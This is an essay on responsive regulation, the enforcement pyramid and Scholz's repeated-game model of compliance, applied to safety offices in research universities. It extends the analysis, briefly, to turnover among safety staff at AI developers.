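# Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid inside research organizations

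## Enforcers and scientists inside a research organization

Responsive regulation is the theory that an enforcer should start with persuasion, move to sanctions only when persuasion fails, and step back down once the other side cooperates. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave the theory its standard form in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They wrote mainly about government agencies that oversee companies, but much enforcement happens inside organizations, where an office or a committee oversees colleagues. University safety staff inspect professors' laboratories, and hospital committees decide whether a physician may continue a trial. It is unclear whether the theory applies in these cases, because the enforcer and the scientist share an employer and the scientist usually has the higher standing.

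### Two styles of enforcement

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes an American research university, under the pseudonym Eastern University, where laboratory buildings were short of space and bicycles, copy machines, freezers, centrifuges and shelves of experiments in progress lined the corridors. City regulations called for clear exits and main corridors. Scientists kept asking the coordinator responsible for laboratory compliance how much clearance that meant, so he asked the university's safety specialist for a number. The specialist didn't have one. He judged each corridor separately, based on who worked there, what they did, the building and sometimes the city block, and advised accordingly.

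A city building inspector had recently dealt with the same problem, cluttered corridors, by "dumping" a building, ordering everyone out until the corridors were clear enough to satisfy him. Many of the laboratories ran day and night, and an unplanned interruption can destroy an experiment, so the scientists begged the coordinators to find out what would pass the next inspection.

The specialist practised cooperative enforcement, which relies on advice, negotiation and allowance for circumstances. The inspector came close to deterrent enforcement, which relies on detecting and punishing violations of the written rules. Emptying a building is formally a precaution, but it harmed the scientists as a penalty would, and they reacted to it as one. The wording of the rule allowed either style, because it let an inspector remove obstacles if he believed that they impeded an evacuation but did not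 specify whether to start with a quiet word or empty the building.

Researchers have criticized both styles. Silbey, in *Organizational Challenges to Regulatory Enforcement and Compliance*, summarizes the complaints that negotiated enforcement failed to reach the goals legislators had announced, while strict enforcement led companies to do the minimum and spend heavily on lawyers and lobbying. In practice, most agencies lean towards cooperation. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, cites a 1986 study of Australian regulators by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite, which found that agencies relied largely on education, advice and persuasion and kept formal sanctions for egregious or persistent breaches.

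Responsive regulation puts the two styles in sequence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the sequence as an enforcement pyramid, with frequent persuasion at the wide base and rare, severe sanctions at the tip. For a business, the top sanction may be the loss of its licence. Scott explains that persuasion depends on the enforcer's capacity to escalate. The enforcer should also forgive and de-escalate when the other side complies. Braithwaite later attributed the theory's influence to its handling of mixed evidence. In a passage quoted in the Regulatory Frontlines blog post *Responsive regulation (2)*, he wrote that "sometimes punishment works and sometimes it backfires", and that the same is true of persuasion. Silbey calls Ayres and Braithwaite's book more normative than empirical, because it assumed that the conditions for collaborative regulation already existed.

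### How enforcement moved inside the organization

Ten years before the book, Braithwaite (1982) proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* that companies do most of the enforcing themselves, because no government can afford to inspect every workplace properly. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members; the following year the federal securities regulator inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association. Company inspections could also be more thorough. The headquarters of an American drug company sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming.

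Insiders can also do things that a government inspector has no legal power to do. One quality manager suspected that when a test showed a drug at 80 percent strength, his laboratory staff would assume an error and write down 100 percent. He slipped weak samples into their work to see whether they would report them.

But a company that can police itself may not want to. Voluntary self-regulation, in Braithwaite's view, stops the violations that cost a company money and commonly fails where compliance is expensive. His remedy, enforced self-regulation, works as follows:

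1. Each company writes rules that fit its own operations.
2. A government agency approves the rules or sends them back, after outside groups have had a chance to comment. From then on, breaking them is an offence.
3. An internal compliance group inspects the company and recommends discipline.
4. The agency audits that group and makes only occasional inspections of its own.
5. If management overrules the group, its director must report this to the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.

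The fifth step matters most because it gives a subordinate some power over superiors. The closest equivalent Braithwaite found in science was the quality assurance unit, an internal watchdog that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require in drug-testing laboratories in 1978. The unit had to report to the company's management. The FDA decided not to ask for its findings routinely, because industry argued that the unit would write less frankly if it expected the government to read its reports. Braithwaite proposed a compromise in which the reports stay private as long as management acts on them.

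Management systems, which came later, are sets of roles, training courses, checklists, inspections and databases that an organization uses to record and correct its own conduct. Eastern University got one after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it in 1999. The inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations in five days, though both sides regarded all but one as minor. According to Huising and Silbey, the EPA was more troubled that practices differed between laboratories and that nobody could show who was responsible for what. The university signed a consent decree, a negotiated settlement in which it admitted no violation and promised to invent a management system for research laboratories. The EPA normally allows six to twelve months to comply with such a decree, but it gave Eastern five years, partly because it hoped the system would be a model that other universities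 could use.

Eastern's system placed legal responsibility in the academic hierarchy and final disciplinary authority in a university-wide committee. Escalation therefore stayed inside the university, whereas Braithwaite had wanted a way to escalate to the state. This difference may matter a good deal. Silbey reports that the legal scholar Jodi Short argues self-regulation can work when it is backed by robust government regulation, but that governments more often resort to it where their own regulation is weak.

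### Who can do what to whom

Titles vary between institutions. The table follows Eastern's arrangements as described in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) and adds the committees that review individual studies.

| Party | What it can do to the others |
|---|---|
| Principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads a laboratory or study | Directs the laboratory's members; acts on or ignores what inspectors report; bears formal responsibility for compliance |
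| Laboratory members (students, postdoctoral researchers, technicians) | Do most of the hands-on work; one of them serves as safety representative, inspects weekly and can take problems to the PI |
| Department safety coordinator | Inspects, advises, and can go to the PI or over the PI's head to the department |
| EHS office, the compliance office for environment, health and safety | Trains people, joins formal inspections twice a year, reports findings, advises everyone above |
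| Department head and department safety committee | Decide how serious a finding is and press the PI to correct it |
| Review committees for research on people or animals | Approve a study's protocol, its written plan, and can suspend it |
| University-wide safety committee and senior administrators | Can cut off materials or funds, close a laboratory or dismiss a scientist |
| Outside agency | Inspects, seeks fines and negotiates binding agreements; in grave cases prosecutors may follow |

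The PI has the most freedom in daily work and is also the person who may face prosecution. In October 2008 safety staff at the University of California, Los Angeles, inspected the temporary laboratory of the chemist Patrick Harran and sent him a report with 31 findings. Most concerned things like missing signs and badly labelled waste, but the inspectors also found too much flammable liquid and people working without lab coats. A 23-year-old technician in the laboratory later died of burns from a chemical that ignites in air. In December 2011 prosecutors brought felony charges against Harran and the university's governing board. They dropped the charges against the board in 2012, after the university accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory. The case against Harran was still pending when Huising and Silbey wrote. They interpreted the indictment as placing final responsibility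 with the PI, an idea they thought Harran had probably never absorbed in his training.

Laboratories can also be unsafe for reasons other than a PI's defiance. A PI cannot repair a broken fume hood or eyewash station and has to wait for the facilities office, which at Eastern was notoriously behind. Harran's laboratory was crowded because his permanent one was not ready. Scientists at Eastern felt ignored by the administration about as often as the safety staff felt ignored by the scientists.

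Outside agencies also differ in their powers. The EPA can threaten heavy fines, while the U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates and makes recommendations. The board's *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011) reports on an explosion that seriously injured a graduate student. The board found that the PIs and the chemistry department had exercised too little safety oversight, and it asked the American Chemical Society to write guidelines for evaluating laboratory hazards.

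### How an internal office differs from a state agency

An internal office shares an employer with the people it oversees, which helps it in some ways. Its staff know the work and can ask anyone anything, and a company can discipline people without proof beyond reasonable doubt. But enforcers tend to go easier on people they share a history with. Scott notes that some agencies rotate their inspectors so they don't get to know firms too well. A campus safety officer may deal with the same professors for decades. A common employer does not guarantee good will either. A production manager in Guatemala called the auditors from headquarters "a pain in the ass" when Braithwaite asked whether he saw them as part of his team.

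Braithwaite worried less about divided loyalty than about pressure from above. In the drug companies he studied, compliance staff earned promotion by finding problems, and many of them were tough. But a marketing manager with impatient customers might press them to pass a batch that was almost good enough, and executives could punish them through budgets, travel approvals and office space. Some companies protected the quality director by allowing only the president to overrule the director's decisions, and only in writing. Presidents were seldom willing to, because one batch was not worth the risk. This evidence comes from Braithwaite's own interviews at manufacturers, for whom a bad batch means lawsuits and lost customers. A university has weaker commercial reasons to side with its inspectors against a laboratory that brings in grants.

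Rank is another difference. Many of the drug companies' inspectors held doctorates. At Eastern, the faculty had the highest status on campus, while the safety staff were part of the administration. The biology department's coordinator had been a technician at a local hospital. A state inspector may also have less education than the professor whose laboratory he visits, but he has legal authority.

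An internal office also cannot fine a professor. Enforcers without formal sanctions can sometimes still apply pressure. Scott describes British bodies, including the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, that had no power to punish the public bodies they oversaw but took their findings to the press when advice and warnings failed. A campus office could hardly do the same, because it would be shaming its own employer, but it can tell someone higher up.

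It therefore depends on superiors for its strongest sanctions. Eastern's head of radiation protection told colleagues that in more than 25 years only three incidents had reached the top of the university. Huising and Silbey recount one in which a scientist had deliberately broken rules and the president recommended dismissal. So few cases could mean that persuasion settled nearly everything lower down, or that the people with the power to punish preferred not to hear about problems.

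### Why universities let laboratories differ

George Shultz, the former US secretary of state, used to tell students at Stanford that in a university "you aren't supposed to tell anyone to do anything". One reason is that universities are what organization theorists call loosely coupled, meaning that their parts respond to one another only weakly. Huising and Silbey list the benefits: a laboratory can adapt to its own circumstances, a failure in one unit need not damage the rest, and scientists keep control over their work, which many of them regard as a condition of doing it well. Faculty also govern themselves through committees and consensus, alongside a hierarchical administration. Lawmakers designed most environmental and workplace rules for mass production, and a rule that suits a factory line may make little sense in a laboratory where the procedures change every month.

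The drawback is that responsibility becomes hard to trace. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a report on safety in academic chemistry, concluded that it is often much harder to determine who is responsible in a university than in industry. The EPA's inspectors had the same trouble at Eastern, where some laboratories were models of good practice and others had no accidents but could not show what they did to prevent them. Faculty could fairly reply that Eastern had never had a toxic release or a spill. But serious accidents are rare, so an outsider cannot tell from a clean record whether a particular laboratory works safely or has been lucky.

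Universities are an extreme case, but Huising and Silbey expect similar pockets of privilege wherever an organization depends on people it cannot easily replace or second-guess, such as executives, physicians or employees with valuable connections. The same question arises at AI developers, which employ safety teams to judge and sometimes restrain the work of researchers they badly want to keep. Like a campus safety office, such a team works for the same employer as the people it oversees, and it usually needs senior executives' support to stop anything.

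## Why persuading first can work, and how staff turnover undermines it

An enforcer who starts with persuasion risks that the other side will agree to change and then not do it. Starting with punishment avoids that risk but may antagonize people who would have complied if asked. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modeled enforcement as a repeated game between an agency and a firm to work out when persuasion is worth the risk. His answer depends largely on whether the two sides expect to meet again. In a research organization they often don't, because students graduate, postdoctoral researchers move on and safety staff change jobs.

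### The enforcement game

In each round the firm chooses to comply or evade, and the agency chooses between cooperative and deterrent enforcement. Neither learns the other's choice until the round is over. Scholz based his figures on two air pollution cases he had investigated in California. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, for less money. In another, a firm fought a similar rule in court, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency.

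Scholz assigned rough numbers to these two outcomes and imagined two others. A firm might mislead a trusting agency about its emissions, or an agency might let a firm develop its own method and then demand the scrubber as well.

| | Agency cooperates | Agency deters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Voluntary compliance: firm pays $2 million (r), pollution falls by 100 tons | Harassment: firm pays $4 million (s), pollution falls by 125 tons |
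| **Firm evades** | Opportunism: firm pays $1 million (t), pollution falls by 50 tons | Legal battle: firm pays $3 million (p), pollution falls by 75 tons |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker", the game theorists' word for someone who cooperates with a cheat. The firm's payoffs are negative because they are costs. In millions of dollars, t = −1, r = −2, p = −3 and s = −4.

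Suppose the agency and the firm meet only once. If the agency cooperates, the firm pays $1 million for evading and $2 million for complying. If the agency deters, the firm pays $3 million for evading and $4 million for complying. Evading saves the firm $1 million either way, and deterrence gets the agency 25 more tons whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency punishes, which leaves the firm paying $3 million and the agency with 75 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have done better by cooperating, with the firm paying $2 million and the agency getting 100 tons.

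### When tit for tat works

Repetition can change the result if the agency plays tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then repeats whatever the other side did last. The agency uses deterrence against firms that evaded in the last round and cooperates with the rest. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had tested the strategy in computer tournaments, where it played matches of about 200 rounds against entries from game theory experts. A tit-for-tat player doesn't outscore its opponent in a match, but the strategy did consistently well across opponents because it never cheats first, retaliates at once, forgives almost as quickly and is easy to understand.

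Whether a firm should comply with such an agency depends on how much it cares about the next round. Scholz calls this weight w. If w is 0.8, a cost of $1 million in the next round counts as $800,000 now. Against a tit-for-tat agency, the firm's main plans are worth:

- comply in every round: r + wr + w²r + … = r/(1 − w)
- evade in every round: t + wp + w²p + … = t + wp/(1 − w)
- alternate, starting with evasion: t + ws + w²t + … = (t + ws)/(1 − w²)

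Complying beats constant evasion when w > (t − r)/(t − p), and it beats alternating between evasion and compliance when w > (t − r)/(r − s). Axelrod showed that if neither of those plans does better than complying, no other plan does.

Scholz added the case of a firm that has already evaded and is thinking of reforming. The agency will deter it in the coming round whatever it does, so the firm must comply once at the highest cost, s, before the agency forgives it. This adds the conditions w > (p − s)/(r − s) and w > (p − s)/(t − p). Two of the four conditions always imply the rest, which leaves:

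**w > max[(t − r)/(r − s), (p − s)/(t − p)]**

With the California figures, both fractions are 1/2, so the firm should comply if w is above 0.5. A firm that evades once saves $1 million now, but in the next round the agency deters, and the firm, complying again, pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion is therefore worthwhile only if the firm values next round's money at less than half of this round's.

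Scholz thought most firms would pass this test easily. Financial experts put the cost of capital for an average industrial corporation at 18 to 20 percent a year, which he translated into a w of about 0.8. At that value, complying forever costs the equivalent of $10 million today, alternating costs $11.7 million and constant evasion costs $13 million.

### The chance of meeting again

Scholz defines w as the player's discount factor for future money multiplied by the player's estimate of the chance that there will be another round. He could treat that chance as close to 1, because a firm and a government agency will almost certainly keep meeting as long as both survive. A particular scientist and safety officer can't assume that they will keep meeting.

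The following calculation uses Scholz's numbers but is not his own. If patience is 0.8 and w must exceed 0.5, the chance of another round must exceed 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A scientist who thinks another round is less likely than that will do better by evading. The same threshold applies if the safety officer leaves and is replaced by a successor who knows nothing of the past and starts with persuasion. An evader then still faces future rounds, but nobody retaliates for the last one.

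Either the scientist or the officer can leave, so the chance that both stay is the product of their individual chances. If each has an 80 percent chance of staying until the next round, the chance that both stay is 64 percent, which is just enough. At 75 percent each, it falls to 56 percent, which is too low.

The length of a round matters even more. Scholz suggests treating a round as the time the agency needs to find out, with reasonable certainty, what the firm did. Doubling it from one year to two lowers patience from 0.8 to 0.64. With rounds of six months, cooperation can survive a yearly chance of separation of nearly 70 percent. The limit drops to 37.5 percent with rounds of one year, about 12 percent with two years, and less than 1 percent with three. If rounds last longer than about 3.1 years, even people who never leave would do better by evading.

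A scientist's costs and patience may be very different from those of a California manufacturer, so the exact thresholds shouldn't carry much weight. But the multiplication holds for any set of payoffs, so slow detection and high turnover make each other worse.

### Who stays long enough

A tenured PI and a long-serving safety specialist come closest to the firm and agency in Scholz's model. Eastern's head of radiation protection had more than 25 years of experience, and many of the professors he dealt with could expect to see him again. For such a pair, w stays near 0.8, but it can fall even if neither of them leaves. Scholz points out that a firm close to bankruptcy cares little about future rewards, and a PI whose last grant is running out may be in a similar position.

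Students and postdoctoral researchers usually know roughly when they will leave, and in a round that a player knows to be the last, w is zero. On Scholz's numbers, a student who stays for five years, with one round a year, should comply until the final year. Evading a year earlier would save $1 million but raise the final year's cost from $1 million to $3 million. This holds only while the officer plays tit for tat. If the officer comes to expect evasion from departing students and is strict with all of them in their last year, they gain nothing by complying the year before, and the incentive to evade moves back a year. A student on a summer project has only one round, so w is zero from the start.

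Turnover is one argument for holding the PI responsible. The PI will be there for the next inspection, and students have reasons to care about the PI's opinion even after they leave, such as needing letters of recommendation. A safety officer with little direct influence over a student may therefore still have some through the PI.

Rotating inspectors deliberately breaks up their relationships with companies. Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which Ayres and Braithwaite revisit in *Responsive Regulation*, found that agencies were more likely to be cooperative when they oversaw fewer companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same companies and recruited inspectors from the industry. Scholz's model would predict all of this, but so would the theory of capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Repeated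 contact gives both sides time to find out whether the other can be corrupted, which is why police corruption is more common in vice squads than among officers who deal with burglars.

Rotating inspectors guards against capture, but it also inhibits cooperation, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge in *Tripartism* (1991). If three inspectors share a set of laboratories and draw their visits at random, a laboratory has a one in three chance of seeing the same inspector next time. That is well below 0.625, which makes cooperation harder unless the inspectors share what they know.

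Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party to prevent capture. In workplace safety, this could be an elected union representative who accompanies the inspector, receives the inspection report and can prosecute if the inspector won't. A representative who stays while inspectors come and go would also remember what each inspector had agreed to.

The effect of EHS staff departures on compliance depends on how many staff leave and how often the office effectively checks. A PI who is certain to stay and faces one effective check a year still has reason to comply if the office loses a third of its staff annually, but not if it loses half. Personnel and inspection records would show whether a given university's turnover is too high for its rate of effective checks.

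AI companies have better-known turnover figures, but these cover staff in general, not safety teams. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, compared the companies' employee retention. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's figure is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Fortune (2026) reported newer data from the talent-data company Zeki on how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left.

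| Company | Still employed after two years | Hires per departure | w for two colleagues, yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 0.64 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 0.62 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 0.54 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | 0.51 |

The last column is again a calculation from Scholz's numbers. It assumes that a safety researcher and a colleague on a product team each leave at the company's average rate and independently of each other. The chance that both are still there after one year then equals the chance that either one alone is still there after two. This chance is above 0.5 at all four companies, but only slightly at OpenAI and Meta.

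If it took two years to discover that a team had ignored safety advice, every company in the table would fall below the line. With six-month rounds, they would all be comfortably above it. Short rounds are plausible at companies that release new models every few months, but only if somebody checks after each release.

The number of hires per departure is harder to use because it also depends on growth. A company that doubles in size with 22 hires per departure loses about 5 percent of its original staff, while one that grows by a tenth with two hires per departure loses 10 percent. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2, which could reflect slower hiring as well as more departures.

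The public evidence on turnover among safety staff consists mostly of individual departures. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within a single week. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) noted that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction.

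A list like this leaves out everyone who stayed, so it can't give a turnover rate. But it suggests that averages can mislead, because when a head of safety leaves, every team that had learned what that person would and wouldn't accept has to start again. A reorganization can have the same effect even if nobody resigns, though merging safety with research could also have the opposite effect by making the same people meet more often.

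### Can records and organizations replace people?

A university keeps its files when a safety officer leaves, so the threat remains if the new officer reads the file and treats last year's evader accordingly. Scholz's players are organizations, which he assumes act through stable routines. A firm's approach to compliance depends partly on the beliefs and skills of the responsible employees and partly on how far the firm has built these into its procedures. A laboratory's habits probably persist in much the same way, as new members copy the people already there.

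Records can be included in the calculation above because they raise the chance that the next enforcer knows what happened. Multiplying that chance by patience and by the chance that the scientist stays gives w, which has to exceed 0.5. Take a PI who is certain to stay and a safety office that loses half its staff each year. Without records, w is 0.4, and the PI should evade. If successors act on the file half the time, w rises to 0.6. Imperfect records can therefore be enough, so Eastern's management system, with its database of inspections, could make a real difference even if staff used it carelessly.

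But keeping records gives a departing student no reason to care about the next inspection unless the records follow the student to the next job. Safety staff also often give warnings orally, so many warnings are never recorded.

The bargains that make cooperation worthwhile may be the hardest things to record. In Scholz's California case, the firm developed its alternative method without formal approval. It sent the agency letters about its progress, but officials would discuss them only unofficially, by phone, and had to consent tacitly without knowing whether the firm's estimates were right. If those officials had left, a successor would have found the firm's letters but no promise from the agency, and could have demanded the scrubber after all. Eastern's safety specialist, who judged each cluttered corridor by who worked there and what they did, would have been similarly hard to replace.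 Files are likely to record violations better than the reasons for overlooking them, so a scientist who has cooperated for years may find a new officer stricter than the old one.

### What else moves the threshold

Turnover matters less when cooperating costs the firm little. Scholz shows this with a second, invented example about workplace safety, in which the firm's four possible costs are $9,000, $9,400, $9,800 and $10,000. He then changes one condition at a time. The right-hand column below converts his results into the chance of another round that a firm with patience of 0.8 would need to cooperate.

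| Condition | w needed | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Better monitoring of compliant firms adds $150 to the cost of complying | 0.92 | More than 1, so impossible |
| Cooperative enforcement lets firms use methods that cost 10 percent less | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Penalties are lighter for firms that try to comply and under cooperative enforcement | 0.24 | 0.30 |

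Firms cooperate partly so that the inspector will leave them alone, so checking willing firms more closely can make them stop cooperating. Flexibility encourages cooperation, and a 10 percent saving makes up for a great deal of turnover. A safety office with high turnover therefore has good reason to let scientists meet a rule's purpose in their own way. Unfortunately, a successor is least likely to find this kind of arrangement in the file.

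Scholz lists several conditions in which cooperation may fail. An agency may be unable to tell which firms are complying. According to figures he cites, the US workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, had 1,515 sites per inspector, while California's milk and dairy division, which had a reputation for cooperation, had 63. Firms also differ, so a standard that suits the average firm is too strict for some and too lenient for others.

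The agency may also gain political support by going easy on the firm. If that support is worth more to it than 25 tons of pollution, an agency facing the California payoffs will cooperate whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade in every round. The same could happen to a campus safety office that depends on faculty goodwill for its budget. Pressure after an accident can instead make an agency or safety office strict with everyone.

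As more firms comply, an ambitious agency can spend the money it saves on inspecting them more closely, until they all face the original level of scrutiny while complying at the higher standard. At that point, the firms would all gain by evading together, though none would gain by evading alone. Competing companies find that hard to organize, but professors might find it easier because they already sit on committees together and govern much of their own work.

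*Tripartism* questions the payoff table's assumption that agencies are usually tempted to harass firms that comply. If they aren't, only the firm's temptation needs controlling, and cooperation is easier to establish. Most campus safety officers seem to lack the temptation to harass, since they gain little from making trouble for a careful PI.

The model remains an argument about incentives. Scholz called for systematic testing in different enforcement settings, and he offered his numbers as illustrations.

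### People who do not calculate

The firm in Scholz's game cares only about cost, whereas Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, starts from the view that most corporate actors comply with the law most of the time simply because it is the law. In his account, the same executive can be a profit-maximizer in one setting and a responsible citizen in another. A regulator who only persuades therefore invites exploitation when executives are maximizing profit, and one who only punishes offends them when they are acting as responsible citizens.

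His evidence comes mainly from interviews and from watching inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite describe nursing home managers who frequently agreed to expensive improvements even in places where the authorities never prosecuted. Asked why, the managers said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. An economist could reply that they must have had some hidden interest in complying, but Ayres and Braithwaite answer that a theory which explains every act of compliance this way can never be wrong, and so explains very little. They also acknowledge that executives who spoke of responsibility quite often failed to act on it.

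Despite their different premises, Scholz and Braithwaite both recommend tit for tat. Scholz argues that forgiveness makes cooperation worthwhile, while Braithwaite argues that it builds a commitment to comply in future. Both also cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price control office during the Second World War. He thought that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would always try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the threat to the 5 percent was convincing. These figures are an official's impressions, not measurements, but they are consistent with both kinds of motive.

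In Braithwaite's view, a student who cares about the people in the next laboratory may label the waste properly on the last day, even though Scholz's calculation gives no reason to. But turnover can still damage a committed person's cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer, Smith, who makes an innocent mistake and meets an auditor who treats him as a cheat. Smith stops thinking about what he owes and sets out to beat the auditor. A new safety officer who doesn't know which scientists have been careful for years can easily treat one of them the way the auditor treated Smith.

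Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, extends the moral argument, hypothesizing that tit for tat succeeds only where regulators have an institutional capacity to keep the law in line with people's sense of right and wrong. The hypothesis draws partly on ethnographic studies of compliance. If it is right, a safety office that enforces rules its scientists consider pointless will have trouble even with low turnover and good records.

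Braithwaite also observed that Scholz's model implies equal power between the players. A safety officer facing a famous professor may have no way to deter him or her. On the California figures, the professor would then pay $1 million for evading and $2 million for complying in every round, and neither patience nor long acquaintance would make compliance cheaper.

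## The enforcement pyramid and the evidence for it

Tit for tat gives an enforcer only two moves, cooperation and punishment. If the one punishment is harsh, the enforcer will often be unwilling to use it, and if it is mild, it may not worry anybody. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid replaces the single punishment with a series of steps.

### How the pyramid works

The example in *Responsive Regulation* has six steps and might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes:

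1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. shutting the plant or suspending the firm's licence for a time
6. taking the licence away permanently

Ayres and Braithwaite cared less about these particular sanctions than about having a graded series, and they expected other fields to need different ones.

The enforcer moves up the pyramid when the current step fails to produce compliance. How far it goes depends on how uncooperative the firm is and on what response people would accept as reasonable. Ayres and Braithwaite want the enforcer to give the firm plenty of warning before each step and enough time to comply. Once the firm complies, the enforcer moves back down, because punishing people who now obey the law damages the enforcer's legitimacy and makes voluntary compliance less likely.

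Regulators can step back down the pyramid and still remember how the other side behaved. Ayres and Braithwaite take from the political theorist Robert Goodin the idea that dealings come in episodes, and that one should forgive between episodes without forgetting. An Australian nursing home inspection, for example, began with a visit, went on to negotiations over the report and a plan of action, and ended after a month or two of follow-up visits. A year or two later the inspectors would return and start again with persuasion, knowing whether the home had kept its earlier promises.

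Graded steps also discourage delay. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed in 1985 that a firm can gain by holding out when it expects the agency to negotiate, because it pays later and may win concessions. Holding out is less attractive if each refusal brings a larger penalty and more frequent inspections.

Ayres and Braithwaite preferred several steps to a switch between cooperation and punishment. To take a laboratory example that is not theirs, suppose a safety office can only advise a PI or close the laboratory. Closure would be far too harsh for a missing label or an overdue training course, so the PI can safely ignore advice about either. Ayres and Braithwaite made the same point with five offences of rising seriousness and two sanctions, which suit only the third and fourth offences. The two least serious offences go unpunished because the public would find either sanction too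 harsh, and the worst draws a penalty so light that a bold firm may decide to accept it. Three more sanctions would cover the other three offences.

They found support for this in criminal justice. Juries that think death is too harsh a sentence for rape won't convict rapists, and many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who would face mandatory prison.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. The state begins by letting an industry regulate itself, then moves to enforced self-regulation, then imposes its own rules with discretion over punishment, and finally makes punishment automatic. Every firm suffers if the state moves up the pyramid, so an industry association has a reason to discipline members who cheat. A university's faculty would have a similar reason to discipline colleagues who break the rules if the administration threatened to replace departments'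 own inspections with central ones.

### Why the top sanction is severe

Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that an agency with a more severe top sanction would be able to settle more cases by persuasion. The idea came partly from a study of 96 Australian agencies, in which Grabosky and Braithwaite identified a group they named "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could shut stations down. These agencies hardly ever used such powers or prosecuted anyone. Observers called the tribunal's method "regulation by raised eyebrows". But Grabosky and Braithwaite could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so their study doesn't show whether an agency had no need of its powers or was afraid to use them.

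The threat should also stay in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a review of more than 50 psychological studies in which rewards, surveillance and deadlines tended to reduce people's motivation once the pressure was gone. People are more likely to adopt a value as their own when the pressure on them is only just enough to make them comply. On this view, the US workplace safety agency did the opposite of what it should have, since its inspectors constantly imposed tiny fines and had no serious sanction to escalate to.

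An agency can sometimes do without a severe sanction if firms believe it has one. In a 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, Keith Hawkins found that the inspectors presented prosecution as the inevitable end of resistance and talked about the humiliation of appearing in court, because the fines were trivial. This kind of bluffing must be harder inside a university, where professors sit on the committees that would decide on a sanction and can find out how rarely those committees have imposed one.

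But internal staff can borrow an outside regulator's power. Braithwaite often saw coal mine safety directors and directors of nursing take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist that it be fixed. One nursing home administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Ayres and Braithwaite also cite evidence from Joseph Rees that corporate safety departments exaggerate how powerful the regulator is. A campus safety officer who warns that the city might empty the building is doing something similar, and after the inspector's visit to Eastern, the scientists had good reason to believe the warning.

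Braithwaite later qualified the claim about severity in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), where he considered research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues on resistance to governments. Nonviolent campaigns were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and a violent wing made a disciplined nonviolent movement less effective. He concluded that this refutes the "benign big gun" as a general theory. Braithwaite (2018) also acknowledged that the evidence for deterrence reducing crime is thin, though he still wanted deterrence as one layer among several. Closing a laboratory is very different from armed struggle, but the 2014 argument shows that a harsher sanction at the top can weaken persuasion below it.

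### Supports and third parties

Sanctions deal with what people do badly. John Braithwaite explains on his website that he and his colleagues later added a pyramid of supports, for finding what people do well and helping them extend it. Industry leaders raise standards, and the regulator uses their example to help others improve. A safety office could do this by helping a laboratory with an unusually good system for storing solvents to improve it further and show it to neighbouring laboratories.

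The addition answers a complaint that Braithwaite had heard in nursing homes. "Why can't you put down something we do right", an administrator asked. Experiments that Ayres and Braithwaite cite also suggest that telling people they are helpful makes them more helpful.

Tripartism is Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to regulatory capture. One example is a union representative who can prosecute when an inspector won't. In other fields, an environmental or consumer group could have the same role, with access to everything the regulator knows and a seat at the negotiations. Such a group can also punish a regulator who ignores a breach. Axelrod's simulations suggested that compliance becomes much more stable when somebody punishes those who fail to punish.

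The group might itself become too friendly with the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let rival groups, and rivals within the group, compete for its place. This requires making information about the deals widely available, so that rivals can find grounds for complaint. Ayres and Braithwaite also concede that tripartism won't work where the weaker party has no power base and no information.

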